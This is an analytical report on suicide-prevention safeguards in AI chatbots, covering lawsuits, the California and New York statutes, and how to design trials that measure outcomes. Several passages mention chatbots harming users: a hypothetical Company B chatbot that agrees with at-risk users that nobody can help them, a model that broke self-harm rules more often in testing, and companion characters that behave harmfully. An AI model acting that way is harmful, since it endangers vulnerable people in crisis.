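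*Inpatient suicide in psychiatric settings* traces the contracts to a report that covered 600 cases and found no suicides among the patients who had agreed to one. The contracts became popular, and a later survey found that 79% of psychiatric units in Ohio used them. Other researchers have since found little or no evidence that they work. In one survey, 41% of 152 psychiatrists had a patient who died by suicide or made a serious attempt after agreeing to a contract. This shows that contracts can fail, but not how often, because the survey didn't count the patients who agreed to one and stayed safe.

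Some nurses admitted to using the contracts to protect themselves legally rather than to help the patient, which is defensive practice. Others used them to relieve their own anxiety. The contracts were also poor legal protection, because clinicians who had one sometimes assessed the patient's risk less thoroughly. *Clinician Maladaptive Anxious Avoidance in the Context of Implementation of Evidence-Based Interventions* adds that clinicians who fear liability may also send too many patients to emergency rooms or crisis centers. Miers and Yeh expect something similar of chatbots.

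The contracts may also do harm. According to *Safety Planning*, patients may hide suicidal thoughts to avoid disappointing the clinician they promised. Safety plans have largely replaced the contracts. In a small trial with American soldiers, reported in *Self-harm and suicide in adults*, 3 of 64 people who made a crisis response plan later reported a suicide attempt, compared with 5 of 33 who made a contract. The trial compared the two directly, but eight attempts are too few to show much about which works better.

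Fear of lawsuits seems to have helped keep no-suicide contracts, a poor safeguard, in use, but it wasn't the only cause. The contracts began as a way to involve patients in judging their own risk. Families could sue when the contracts were popular and could still sue as safety plans replaced them, so the threat of lawsuits didn't stop clinicians from switching to a better safeguard.

The effect of liability on medical care in general is better measured. In the US military health system, active-duty patients treated by military doctors on a base can't sue for malpractice, but family members, retirees and anyone treated at a civilian hospital can. *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (NBER, 2018) describes how the economists Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber used this rule to study nearly 12 million people covered between 2003 and 2013.

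One study compared the hospital care active-duty patients received on base, where they couldn't sue, with the care they received off base, where they could. To allow for other differences between military and civilian hospitals, it made the same comparison for patients who could sue in either place. It also examined closures of base hospitals, which moved some patients from doctors they couldn't sue to doctors they could. Both methods showed that patients who couldn't sue received about 5% less care. They had 22% less diagnostic testing, with no evidence of worse health.

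Doctors can later show test results to a jury, so the large effect on testing fits the theory that lawsuits encourage visible effort. But the published version, Frakes and Gruber (2019), describes the evidence as "suggestive," and a 5% effect on total spending is modest.

The study also gives weaker support for shielding chatbot companies from lawsuits than it first appears to. A military doctor whom patients can't sue still needs a license, answers to superior officers and sees the patient in person. Chatbot companies have fewer such checks, so removing the threat of lawsuits might do more harm. Military doctors are also more likely than other doctors to earn a salary, which gives them less reason to order extra tests for money. The study is best read as evidence that liability can lead to extra medical care of little value in a profession that already has other reasons to be careful.

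### What companies changed after lawsuits

Character.AI and OpenAI have both made several changes since families began to sue chatbot companies. Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026) reports that Character.AI added pop-ups that direct users to mental health resources and later stopped users under 18 from having back-and-forth conversations with its characters. Those users can now make only one-time stories or videos.

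| When | What changed | An earlier lawsuit | Message or redesign |
|---|---|---|---|
| From late 2024 | Character.AI's pop-ups | Garcia's, October 2024 | Message |
| September 2025 | OpenAI's parental controls | The Raines', August 2025 | Redesign, but a parent has to link accounts |
| October 2025 | Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors, announced that month | More families', September 2025 | Redesign |
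| January 2026 | OpenAI's age prediction, which estimates whether a user is under 18 | The Raines' | Redesign |
| May 2026 | OpenAI's Trusted Contact | The Raines' | Redesign, but the user has to nominate someone |
| October 2026 | OpenAI's tighter limits on information about mass attacks | British Columbia's, September 2026 | Redesign |

Most of these changes are redesigns. If companies cared only about leaving a record, we would expect them to add banners instead, which are cheaper and don't drive customers away. Character.AI's ban was especially costly because it removed the product's main feature for an entire group of users.

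But a redesign may not reach many people. Chapman and colleagues report that few users of digital platforms take up optional safety tools, and most keep the default settings. Age prediction and the ban on open-ended chat require no setup, so they probably affect far more people than parental controls and Trusted Contact, which someone has to set up before a crisis.

The ban also protected minors by keeping them away from the characters, not necessarily by making the characters safer. Liao and colleagues' 2026 tests of companion apps, which mostly used Character.AI characters, found a high rate of harmful behavior. The choice of characters may have made the results look worse, but they still suggest that two years of lawsuits had not fixed the product for the adults who could still use it.

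The lawsuits may not explain everything in the table, because the companies were under other pressure too. Senate Democrats began examining the safety of companion apps in 2025. That September, the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer-protection agency, opened an inquiry into seven AI companies, according to Tech Justice Law's *Ensuring AI Safety*. Senators then introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would let people bring product-liability claims against AI companies in federal court, and California passed its first law on companion chatbots. Character.AI announced its ban at the end of October, within weeks of the inquiry, the Senate bill and the California law, so we can't tell from the dates which pressure mattered most.

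OpenAI was probably already working on some changes when the Raines sued, since it announced its plan for parental controls and the idea of a trusted emergency contact for teenagers that same day. The lawsuit may still have sped up the parental controls.

Comparing companies that families have sued with companies they haven't would provide only limited evidence of whether lawsuits improve safeguards. Every company's lawyers can read the complaint against a rival, so a company may make changes to avoid being sued next. If both groups improved by the same amount, lawsuits might have had no effect, or they might have affected the whole industry.

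Lawsuits don't guarantee steady progress either. In August 2026, while the coordinated cases were pending in San Francisco, OpenAI released a model that broke the company's self-harm rules more often in simulated conversations than the model it replaced.

Miers and Yeh predict that companies will fall back on hotline messages, and chatbots' replies offer a rough check on this. Nepal and colleagues' tests in September 2026 partly fit the prediction, since nearly every first reply contained a referral. But the newer models repeated the referral less than the versions they replaced, and most of them kept asking whether the user was safe.

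So far, companies under legal pressure have mostly kept redesigning their products and talking to users in distress. This fits what the plaintiffs' lawyers argue better than what Miers and Yeh argue, but it doesn't show that lawsuits caused the changes or that the changes helped anyone. Larger verdicts could still make companies more cautious.

### Settlements and Character.AI's bankruptcy

A settlement can pay a family years before a trial would, and with much less risk. Garcia's case was one of five that Character.AI agreed to settle in January 2026. In The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Social media on steroids* (2026), the company describes a "comprehensive settlement" of families' claims over injuries to minors and says it has taken decisive steps on safety, but it does not say that the settlement required any of them. A company can usually reverse a product change it made voluntarily,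 but it can be penalized for breaking a court order.

State attorneys general may be better placed than families to get such orders. Tech Policy Press' *Platform Design Litigation Yields Historic Verdicts Against Meta and Google* notes that they often have more authority to ask a court to change a company's practices. After a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading consumers and endangering children, the state's attorney general also planned to ask a judge to order changes to its platforms. A family that needs money for medical bills or a funeral may have good reasons to accept a settlement that doesn't require design changes.

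Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. In a court document quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), the company blamed its high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement." Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* emphasizes the cost of developing the product, and Dupré (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, mentions serious revenue problems. The ban on chats with minors may have made those problems worse by taking the main product away from some users. The lawsuits probably contributed to the bankruptcy, but the company might have failed without them.

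The bankruptcy gives some support to Miers's concern that lawsuits are hardest on small companies. It also shows a limit to damages as a deterrent. Character.AI reported assets of between $50 million and $100 million, so a verdict the size of New Mexico's would have been several times what it owned. Once a possible verdict exceeds a company's assets, the company has no more to lose by making its product more dangerous. But a company as large as Meta can pay $375 million and continue as before. In both cases, a court order could directly require changes to the product, which damages can't do.

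Such an order, or a promise to regulators, also has to bind any new owner if the company is sold. Two days after the bankruptcy filing, a group of state attorneys general told the court that any buyer would have to deal with the company's unresolved safety and privacy problems, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). They did not object to a sale but reserved the right to object later. The company planned to seek a court-supervised sale by the end of 2026 and to wind the platform down if no sale went through, according to Egypt Independent. A new owner could drop the voluntary safeguards, including the ban on open-ended chat with minors, unless a law or the terms of the sale required them.

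### Who would be left to sue

Section 230 is an awkward model for a law shielding chatbot companies from lawsuits. When someone posts a threat on a message board, the victim can still sue the person who wrote it. A chatbot's harmful reply has no other author, so a similar law could leave the injured person with nobody to sue.

Another objection, from a reader of Miers's second Techdirt article, is that Section 230 protects services whether or not they try to prevent harm. A chatbot company with the same protection could cancel its safety work and remain immune. The reader wanted a rule that spares companies acting in good faith but punishes negligent ones.

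Masnick anticipates the objection that a shield would be a giveaway to irresponsible companies. In his Techdirt article, he says the shield should cover thoughtful, helpful support and that companies could still face rules against posing as therapists. This is much more reasonable than blanket immunity, but someone would have to decide whether a particular conversation was thoughtful and helpful. The two sides in a case like the Raines' mostly disagree about that, so the shield would not spare the company the expense of a lawsuit.

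There is little good evidence so far that lawsuits have made chatbots worse, which weakens the case for shielding companies from them. The risk that lawsuits reward the wrong safeguards still matters, but courts can reduce it without granting companies immunity. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that an employer can encourage a neglected task by reducing the reward for the task that competes with it. Similarly, a judge or jury could give little weight to the number of referrals unless the company can also show what happened after them.

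## Checking what statutes make companies count

California's main chatbot statute, Senate Bill 243, requires every operator of a companion chatbot in the state to report each year, starting in July 2027, how many referrals it issued. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on October 13, 2025. The first report covers the preceding calendar year, so companies should have been counting since January 2026.

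### SB 243, clause by clause

As enacted, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025) bars an operator from letting a companion chatbot talk to users unless the operator maintains a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and the operator must publish details of it online. Preventing harmful replies is probably more valuable than making referrals, but an operator complies by maintaining a protocol, and the law sets no standard for how well it must work. The law also has no rule for what the chatbot should do if a user declines the referral.

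If the operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must remind the user at least every three hours that it isn't human and that they should take a break. There is little reason to expect these reminders to help much. The word "knows" also weakens the duty, since an operator that never checks ages will know of few minors.

The law requires operators to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation" but doesn't define the phrase. An operator could comply by checking its classifier against clinicians' judgments, as Slingshot did for Ash, or perhaps by citing a published questionnaire. The requirement covers how the company measures risk, not whether its response helps users. The operator also doesn't have to report what it measures.

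Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is more, plus attorney's fees. This makes small claims worth bringing, but it also gives companies a reason to show referrals too freely. Suppose leaving out a referral after an ambiguous message carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a successful $1,000 claim. The expected cost is ten cents, before legal fees, while showing the referral costs a fraction of a cent. The company therefore saves money by showing the referral even when the user is very unlikely to be at risk, and each referral adds to the total it reports.

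The annual report has three parts: the number of referral notifications, the protocols for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts, and the protocols for prohibiting chatbot replies about suicidal thoughts or actions. The state's Office of Suicide Prevention must post data from it online. The report may include "only the information listed," so a company that learned how many of its users reached a counselor could publish that number only outside the report.

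The law doesn't specify whether a company should count only users in California, or whether it should count a hotline number again when the chatbot repeats it in the same conversation. If every repetition counts, Nepal and colleagues' tests suggest that a user who keeps refusing help could add about eleven to one company's total and one to another's.

### Two companies that report 100,000

Suppose two companies each issue 100,000 referrals in a year. Company A has a fairly accurate classifier, and its chatbot shows each person at risk the referral twice, then asks what is holding them back from calling. Company B flags people carelessly, and its chatbot repeats the phone number ten times to each person at risk, then agrees with those who say that nobody can help them.

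| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Referrals reported to the state | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Referrals shown to people not at risk | 20,000 | 60,000 |
| People at risk who see a referral | 40,000 | 4,000 |
| Share who contact a service because of it | 3% | 0% |
| People helped, if 80% get an answer and 30% of those benefit | 288 | 0 |
| People left worse off by the rest of the conversation | 0 | 200 |

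The calculation for Company A is 40,000 × 0.03 × 0.80 × 0.30 = 288. The two reports could be identical, because Company B could publish the same protocols as Company A and follow them badly.

Changes from year to year are just as hard to interpret. If Company B fixed its classifier and stopped repeating itself, its total could fall from 100,000 to a few thousand, and a reporter comparing the two years might conclude that it had abandoned its users.

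### What the drafts would have counted

Earlier versions of SB 243 would have required operators to report different numbers. Under the March 28, 2025 draft in the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), operators would have had to report how often they detected suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot itself brought up suicide. The draft would also have required regular third-party audits.

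| | March 2025 draft | July 2025 version | Signed law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count of suicidal thoughts detected | Yes | Yes | No |
| Count of times the chatbot raised suicide | Yes | Yes | No |
| Count of referrals issued | No | No | Yes |
| Outside audits | Yes | Yes, independent, with a public summary | No |
| Three-hour reminder | All users | All users | Known minors |

At first the bill became stricter. In April, the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2025) pointed out that the bill didn't say what the state health department should do with the reports, and suggested a different recipient. It also suggested specifying that auditors be independent. By July, the bill sent the reports to the Office of Suicide Prevention and required independent audits.

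Lawmakers removed those provisions late in the session, at some point between the last days of August and the signing on October 13. An Assembly floor analysis, the California Legislature's *SB 243* (2025), still describes both counts and the audits as part of the bill, and it cites a news article dated August 26, so it was written no earlier than that.

Nobody seems to have given a public reason. The same analysis includes objections from a coalition led by TechNet, a technology trade group, which argued that the reports and audits would add significant costs for general-purpose AI models without much benefit to users. TechNet also opposed the three-hour reminders and the right to sue. The final law looks like a compromise, since it drops the audits and narrows the reminder but keeps the right to sue.

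Cost may explain why the audits were dropped, but it doesn't explain the change in what companies count. A company has to detect a risk before it can issue a referral, so counting detections costs about as much as counting referrals. The state didn't need to save money either, since it expected existing staff to collect and publish the data. The requirement may have changed because companies disliked reporting how often a chatbot raised suicide. Publishing that total could help plaintiffs in court, while a total of referrals makes a company look caring. No document in the bill's history confirms this guess.

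The counts dropped from the bill also had serious flaws. A company with a poor detector would have reported fewer suicidal users than a company with a good one. Counting the times a chatbot raised suicide would have made no distinction between encouraging it and asking "Are you thinking about suicide?", which gatekeeper training recommends. The audits would have checked compliance with the bill, which never required evidence that anyone was better off. Losing the audits still matters more than losing the counts, because an independent auditor could at least have asked how a company arrived at its numbers.

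### What Adam's Law added

On September 10, 2026, Newsom signed 13 bills on children's online safety, according to MLex's *Calif. restricts chatbots, bans teens from 'addictive' social media* (2026). One was SB 1119, or Adam's Law, which passed the Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4 (Office of Senator Steve Padilla, *A Victory for Children*). The law brings back audits and adds risk assessments, but only for children's safety.

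From July 2027, an operator that allows child users must assess the risks to them before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, and must document how it has reduced those risks. An independent auditor must examine the operator's compliance by January 2029 and every two years after that. If an assessment finds that a major update increases the risk to children, the operator must be audited before releasing the update.

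The audit report must document any testing of whether the operator's protections work, according to the text on GovBuddy. No other clause in either California law comes as close to requiring evidence of effectiveness, but the law doesn't specify what kind of test is enough. A test of the chatbot's behavior would probably qualify, and the risk assessment clauses encourage one by directing companies to cite the public benchmarks they consulted. The law requires testing with real people only to check whether children and parents can find and use the safety features. Those results are useful, but they are only an early step toward showing that the features protect users.

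Lawmakers also weakened this bill before it became law. *Companion chatbots* (2026), a July analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes a version with annual audits and a yearly public report by the attorney general. That version would also have given qualified researchers access to anonymized audit data and required companies to consider "empirical data from actual use" in their risk assessments. None of this is in the signed law. Successive summaries on CalMatters (2026) show that another version would have required operators to ensure that a chatbot posed no unreasonable risk of harm to minors, but lawmakers removed that duty too.

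The public will see only a high-level summary of each audit. The attorney general gets a longer summary and can obtain the full report "for cause," but must keep it confidential. (GovBuddy's own overview still mentions the attorney general's public report, which the text below it no longer contains.)

Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue don't need an audit until 2032. The exemption spares small companies a large expense, but it probably covers most makers of dedicated companion apps, the apps that did worst in Liao and colleagues' tests. Character.AI would almost certainly have qualified, since its assets were worth far less than $500 million when it filed for bankruptcy.

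Adam's Law leaves SB 243's annual referral count unchanged but deletes its three-hour reminder and other duties toward known minors. The deletion has no date of its own, so it should take effect on January 1, 2027, as most new California laws do. The replacement, a notice that the chatbot repeats "periodically," starts on July 1. On a literal reading, neither law will require a reminder in the six months between, unless another statute fills the gap. After that, a three-hour reminder would be pointless for most children because the default settings will stop them after two hours a day.

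Another new duty requires an operator that knows a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with its chatbot to preserve the relevant conversations for at least three years. These records could eventually help researchers connect what a chatbot said to what happened to a person, which referral counts don't show. They would cover only the worst cases, though, and the operator doesn't have to report how many there are.

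### Rules about what the chatbot says

New York's first companion chatbot law, part of the 2025 state budget, imposes duties much like SB 243's. It requires disclaimers that the chatbot isn't human and hotline referrals for users who express suicidal thoughts (WSKG, 2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed a second law on October 28, 2026. Starting in January 2027, it prohibits a dozen "unsafe" features when a companion chatbot talks to someone under 18 (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). The attorney general can sue for damages and ask a court to shut the chatbot down.

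The banned features include flattery, emotional appeals and any suggestion that the chatbot is human or has a personal relationship with the child, according to the law firm Fox Rothschild. LaCasse explains in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that companies must also check users' ages by several methods, including at least one that doesn't depend on a government ID.

An investigator can test for the features the New York law bans by opening an account as a simulated 14-year-old and reading the replies. The test doesn't require a company report, and showing more banners doesn't help a company pass it, so the law is harder to satisfy with a record alone. But some of the bans could block helpful replies. Read broadly, a ban on emotional appeals might cover "I'm worried about you, please tell your mom tonight." The Business Council of New York State made the wider objection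 that the bill would "effectively ban minors" from essential tools, as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*.

Newsom had vetoed a similar California bill, AB 1064, in 2025 for nearly the same reason. The bill would have barred companies from offering minors any chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or other listed harms. Adam's Law takes a middle position by requiring "reasonable measures" to prevent many of the same behaviors, so a company that took sensible precautions might not have violated the law even if they failed.

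A law signed in July 2026 made Illinois the first state to require independent audits of large AI developers, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The annual audits start in 2028 and examine the risks of a company's models and what it does about them. The company must publish a summary within 30 days and give the state attorney general the report on request, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. These audits are more frequent than California's and give the state more access to the results. But the law applies to developers of the most advanced AI systems, so a small companion app built on somebody else's model would probably fall outside it.

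### The case for simple duties

Simple duties are much easier to enforce than a duty to improve outcomes. A judge can check a transcript for a referral. Measuring an effect on suicide attempts would take a large study, and most companies have too few users at risk to run one. A law that required every operator to prove a benefit might be unenforceable or drive out all but the largest companies.

These statutes also set a minimum standard. Nearly every first reply in Nepal and colleagues' tests already contained a referral, so SB 243 probably changes little at the eight companies they tested, but it may matter more at others. People around the world use more than 100 companion apps, by one estimate in a California Legislature analysis. Many of the companies behind them are unlikely to have a safety team, so a rule they can follow in an afternoon is better than a demanding one they would ignore.

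Publishing the protocols also lets researchers compare what a company says its chatbot does with how the chatbot behaves, and lets an attorney general treat a false description as deception.

Even the referral count can reveal a serious failure. If an app has a million weekly users and they resemble ChatGPT's, about 1,500 of them are at risk in any given week. If that app reported 500 referrals for the whole year, it would be missing nearly everyone at risk. The count is therefore more useful for identifying companies that do almost nothing than for ranking the rest. To identify them, the state would also need to know how many users each app has, which SB 243 doesn't require operators to report.

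These are good arguments for requiring referrals, but weaker ones for counting only referrals. A company could use the same servers to report how many different people saw a referral and how many users it has in total, at almost no extra cost. AB 1988, the failed pause bill, would have added counts of every crisis statement detected and every action taken. None of these figures would show whether anyone was helped, but they would at least stop a company from raising its total by showing the same person referrals repeatedly.

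## Designing a test that measures outcomes

Nobody reading California's referral counts could tell Company A, which helped 288 people, from Company B, which helped none. A trial could separate them, because it compares what happens to similar people who get different safeguards. Designing one takes six steps, and each depends on the one before:

1. Name the harm that the safeguard should prevent.
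2. Choose an outcome that would show whether it did.
3. Choose what to compare the safeguard with.
4. Work out how many people the trial needs.
5. Plan how to follow them, including the ones who leave.
6. Write down the analysis before seeing any results.

Suppose a company's current safeguard is a banner with a phone number, and it wants to test the referral suggested earlier, which asks users whether they will contact a crisis service and what might stop them.

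### From a harm to an outcome

A harm should be defined specifically enough for two people to agree on whether it happened. "A suicide attempt within six months by an adult who told the chatbot about suicidal thoughts" is much better than "poor mental health", which is too vague. That definition also determines who belongs in the trial and how long it has to last. A break prompt is meant to prevent a different harm, such as lost sleep, so it needs a different outcome.

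For a crisis referral, the possible outcomes run from easy to measure to important:

| Outcome | Time until it shows | Who can observe it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A click on the helpline link | Seconds | The company | People click without calling and call without clicking |
| Contact with help | Days | The helpline or the user | The contact may not help |
| Self-rated distress | A day | The user | Many people don't answer, and distress often eases anyway |
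| A suicide attempt | Months | The user or a hospital | Rare, and many attempts never reach a hospital |
| Death by suicide | Months or years | Death records | Very rare |

Contact with help is probably the best main outcome for this trial. It is the step the new referral is supposed to change, and it is common enough to measure. Distress a day later is a useful second outcome, because a call could leave people feeling worse.

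The test should count a user's conversation about the crisis with a counselor, a health professional, a friend or a relative, not only a call to a helpline. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 53 American adults who had turned to a chatbot in a mental health crisis. None reported contacting a helpline afterwards, even when the chatbot kept suggesting one, but 20% sought professional care, 18% talked to a peer, and 22% used a coping skill that the chatbot had suggested. The survey can't show that the chatbots caused any of this, and only four respondents described being actively suicidal at the time. But a trial that counted only helpline calls would have scored all 53 respondents as failures.

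The timing of the distress question matters too. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk for a month with a chatbot that was friendlier or more formal. Right after each chat, people with the friendlier versions felt about 2.5 points better than the others on a 100-point scale. At the end of the month, their emotional health was no different from the others'. A company that asks "How do you feel now?" at the end of a chat may therefore pick the more pleasant safeguard over the more useful one. Waiting a day to ask is an easy precaution, though even a day may be too soon.

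### The heart drugs that passed the wrong test

Contact with help is itself an outcome, but in suicide prevention it is also a surrogate for survival. Doctors have learned that a sensible surrogate can fail badly.

Many people have extra, irregular heartbeats after a heart attack, and those who have many of them are more likely to die. Suppressing the extra beats seemed an obvious way to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this with patients whose extra beats the drugs could suppress. The treatment had therefore already succeeded on the surrogate measure, the number of extra beats, when the researchers randomly assigned patients to a drug or a placebo.

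Researchers stopped a trial of two drugs, encainide and flecainide, early because too many people taking them were dying. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs (8.3%) had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%), according to Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991). Arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to control, killed 43 people on the drugs and 16 on placebo.

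*Outcome based subgroup analysis* describes an earlier warning from a smaller trial of another drug, lorcainide. Within six weeks, 9 of 48 patients on lorcainide had died, compared with 1 of 47 on placebo. The researchers nevertheless called it an effective anti-arrhythmic drug. Of the patients they could still record at week six, only 2 of 24 on lorcainide had severe arrhythmias, compared with 13 of 34 on placebo. But this comparison left out the patients who had died. A chatbot company would make a similar mistake if it measured distress only among users who came back.

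A fall in the number of messages that the classifier flags could mean that users feel better, or only that they have learned to hide their distress.

A surrogate is trustworthy when treatments that improved it in earlier trials also improved the outcome that matters. A correlation isn't enough, because extra heartbeats correlated with a higher risk of death, yet some drugs that suppressed them increased deaths. No chatbot surrogate has this kind of trial evidence. Contact with help is better supported than clicks because evidence links the 988 crisis line to fewer deaths among young people, but that evidence doesn't come from a randomized trial.

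CAST also shows how people can read too much into a good trial. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors later applied its results to patients with heart conditions the trial didn't cover. Similarly, a referral that works for adults using ChatGPT might fail with 14-year-olds on a companion app.

### What to compare it with

The easiest comparison is before and after. It assumes nothing else would have changed, which is rarely true of people in distress. They tend to join a study when they feel bad, and many would have felt better later anyway.

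Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health*, followed 299 American adults who used a chatbot from Slingshot AI, the maker of Ash. Participants' depression symptoms fell by 0.93 standard deviations within ten weeks, a large drop. But everyone got the chatbot, so the study can't show how much of the drop it caused.

A trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot built at Dartmouth College, gives an idea of how much it might not have caused. The researchers recruited 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or an eating disorder. They gave 106 of them the chatbot right away and put the other 104 on an eight-week waiting list. After four weeks, depression scores on a 27-point scale had fallen by 6.13 points with Therabot and 2.63 points on the waiting list, according to Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical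 Trial* (2025). The estimated benefit is

6.13 − 2.63 = 3.50 points

which is still well worth having. But 43% of the improvement in the Therabot group also happened to people who didn't have Therabot. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) instead highlights a 51% average reduction in depression symptoms, which is the change within the Therabot group alone.

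A waiting list is a fairly generous comparison for the chatbot, because people on it know that they aren't getting treatment yet and may not expect to improve. *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, a summary by Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, reports that staff in the Therabot trial had to step in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and corrected 13 inappropriate replies. The trial therefore tested a chatbot under human supervision, which most chatbots don't have. The summary recommends that future trials compare Therabot with another active treatment.

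Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, show why it matters to compare a specialized chatbot with an ordinary one. They randomly assigned adults to use a therapy chatbot, ordinary ChatGPT or neither for three weeks, and analyzed 147 of them. On the most common depression questionnaire, the therapy chatbot group did better than the group with neither by 0.47 standard deviations, and the ChatGPT group did better by 0.44. The therapy chatbot did not significantly outperform ChatGPT on any measure. Without the ChatGPT group, readers might have attributed the benefit to the therapy chatbot's special design. However, the trial was too small to rule out a moderate difference between the two products, and a second depression questionnaire showed no significant benefit from either.

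A word game can serve as an active comparison for a chatbot. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people either to chat with the companion app Replika or to play word games for three weeks, so that both groups had something to do every day.

A company usually can't withhold crisis referrals from half of its users, because California and New York require them and withholding one from somebody in danger would be hard to defend. It can instead randomize between two active safeguards, so that everyone gets a crisis number and half also get the questions. This is the most reliable of the practical designs because random assignment makes the two groups similar apart from chance differences. Its main limit is that it measures only the difference between the safeguards, so if both groups do equally well, the company can't tell whether both safeguards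 help or neither does.

The design also assumes that one group's treatment doesn't affect the other group, which could be false if extra callers from one group made the other wait longer. A trial with 16,400 people, of whom 5% or 6% make contact, would produce only about 900 contacts, too few to affect waits on a national helpline. But after a full release, if 1.35 million ChatGPT users a week are at risk and one more in every hundred calls 988, the line would get 13,500 extra contacts a week, or about 700,000 a year. It expects 11 million contacts in fiscal year 2027, so it would need about 6% more capacity for the trial's result to hold.

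A company can also stage the rollout, releasing a safeguard to some accounts first and the rest later. Companies often release features gradually anyway, so this takes little extra effort. If the company picks the order at random, the accounts still waiting serve as the comparison group. If it starts with volunteers or a single country, such as New Zealand, it has to assume that those users would otherwise have fared like everyone else. In either case, the company has to wait long enough between stages for an effect to appear. The trial of suicide-intervention training for American crisis-line counselors used this design.

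Optional features are harder to test, because the company can't make people use them. OpenAI can't randomly assign someone a friend for Trusted Contact, for instance. An encouragement design gets around this by randomly choosing who receives an invitation. Suppose that the invitation raises the share of at-risk users with a trusted contact from 2% to 12%, and that the share who reach help rises from 5% to 6%. If the extra contacts explain the whole rise, then having one raised the chance of reaching help by

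(6% − 5%) ÷ (12% − 2%) = 10 percentage points

among people who signed up because of the invitation. The "if" is the weak point. An invitation to name a friend might prompt somebody to call that friend the same evening, without ever setting up the feature, and the calculation would credit the feature with the call. It also assumes that the invitation doesn't put off people who would otherwise have signed up. And the result applies only to people who can be persuaded, which leaves out anyone with no friend to name.

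### How many people it takes

To compare two percentages, each group needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

people, where p₁ and p₂ are the rates in the two groups. The 7.85 comes from two conventions. With a 5% significance level, a trial of two equally good safeguards has a 5% chance of wrongly finding a difference. With 80% power, the trial has an 80% chance of detecting the difference it was planned for, if that difference is real. These choices correspond to 1.96 and 0.842 on the normal curve, and (1.96 + 0.842)² ≈ 7.85.

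If 5% of users contact help after the standard banner and the company wants to be able to detect a rise to 6%, it needs

7.85 × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.06 × 0.94) ÷ 0.01² ≈ 8,200 people per group

or 16,400 in all. The same method gives the other percentages in this table. For a score such as distress, the formula is 2 × 7.85 ÷ d², where d is the difference in standard deviations. All the rates are illustrative.

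| Difference the trial should detect | People per group |
|---|---|
| Contact with help doubles, from 5% to 10% | 430 |
| Distress a day later is 0.1 standard deviations lower | 1,600 |
| Contact with help rises from 5% to 6% | 8,200 |
| Attempts fall by half, from 0.5% to 0.25% | 9,400 |
| Attempts fall by a tenth, from 0.5% to 0.45% | 297,000 |
| Deaths fall by a tenth, from 100 to 90 per 100,000 | 1.5 million |

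Halving the difference a test must detect roughly quadruples the number of people it needs, because the difference is squared in the calculation. When the event is rare, even a worthwhile improvement is a tiny difference, so the test needs a very large number of people.

Trials of therapy chatbots can be small because detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations takes only about 100 people per group. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* pooled ten studies with 1,301 participants and found an average effect of that size on depression, but no benefit for anxiety. *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress* found a similar average effect on depression in adolescents and young adults, but the result for generative chatbots, the kind most people now use, was too uncertain to be statistically significant. Trials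 of this size are reasonable for a month of therapy aimed at depression, but they are far too small to detect the effect of changing a crisis message, which a user may read for ten seconds.

What a company can test depends mainly on its size:

- ChatGPT has roughly 1.35 million users at risk in a week, if OpenAI's 2025 estimate still holds. OpenAI could find 16,400 of them in a day. It also has enough users for a trial of attempts, and would need a little over two weeks' worth of at-risk users for a trial of deaths.
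- An app with a million weekly users has about 1,500 at risk in a week if they resemble ChatGPT's. It would need at least 11 weeks to find 16,400 different people, and probably much longer, since many of the same people come back each week.
- An app with 50,000 weekly users has about 75. Finding 16,400 people would take more than four years, so it should test something that might double contact with help, which needs only 860 people, or join a trial with other companies.

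These figures assume that everyone agrees to take part and that the researchers learn what happened to them. OpenAI has enough users to study deaths but doesn't automatically find out when a user dies. Nearly every company could therefore study contact with help and next-day distress, but only a few could study attempts, and studying deaths falls mostly to public health agencies.

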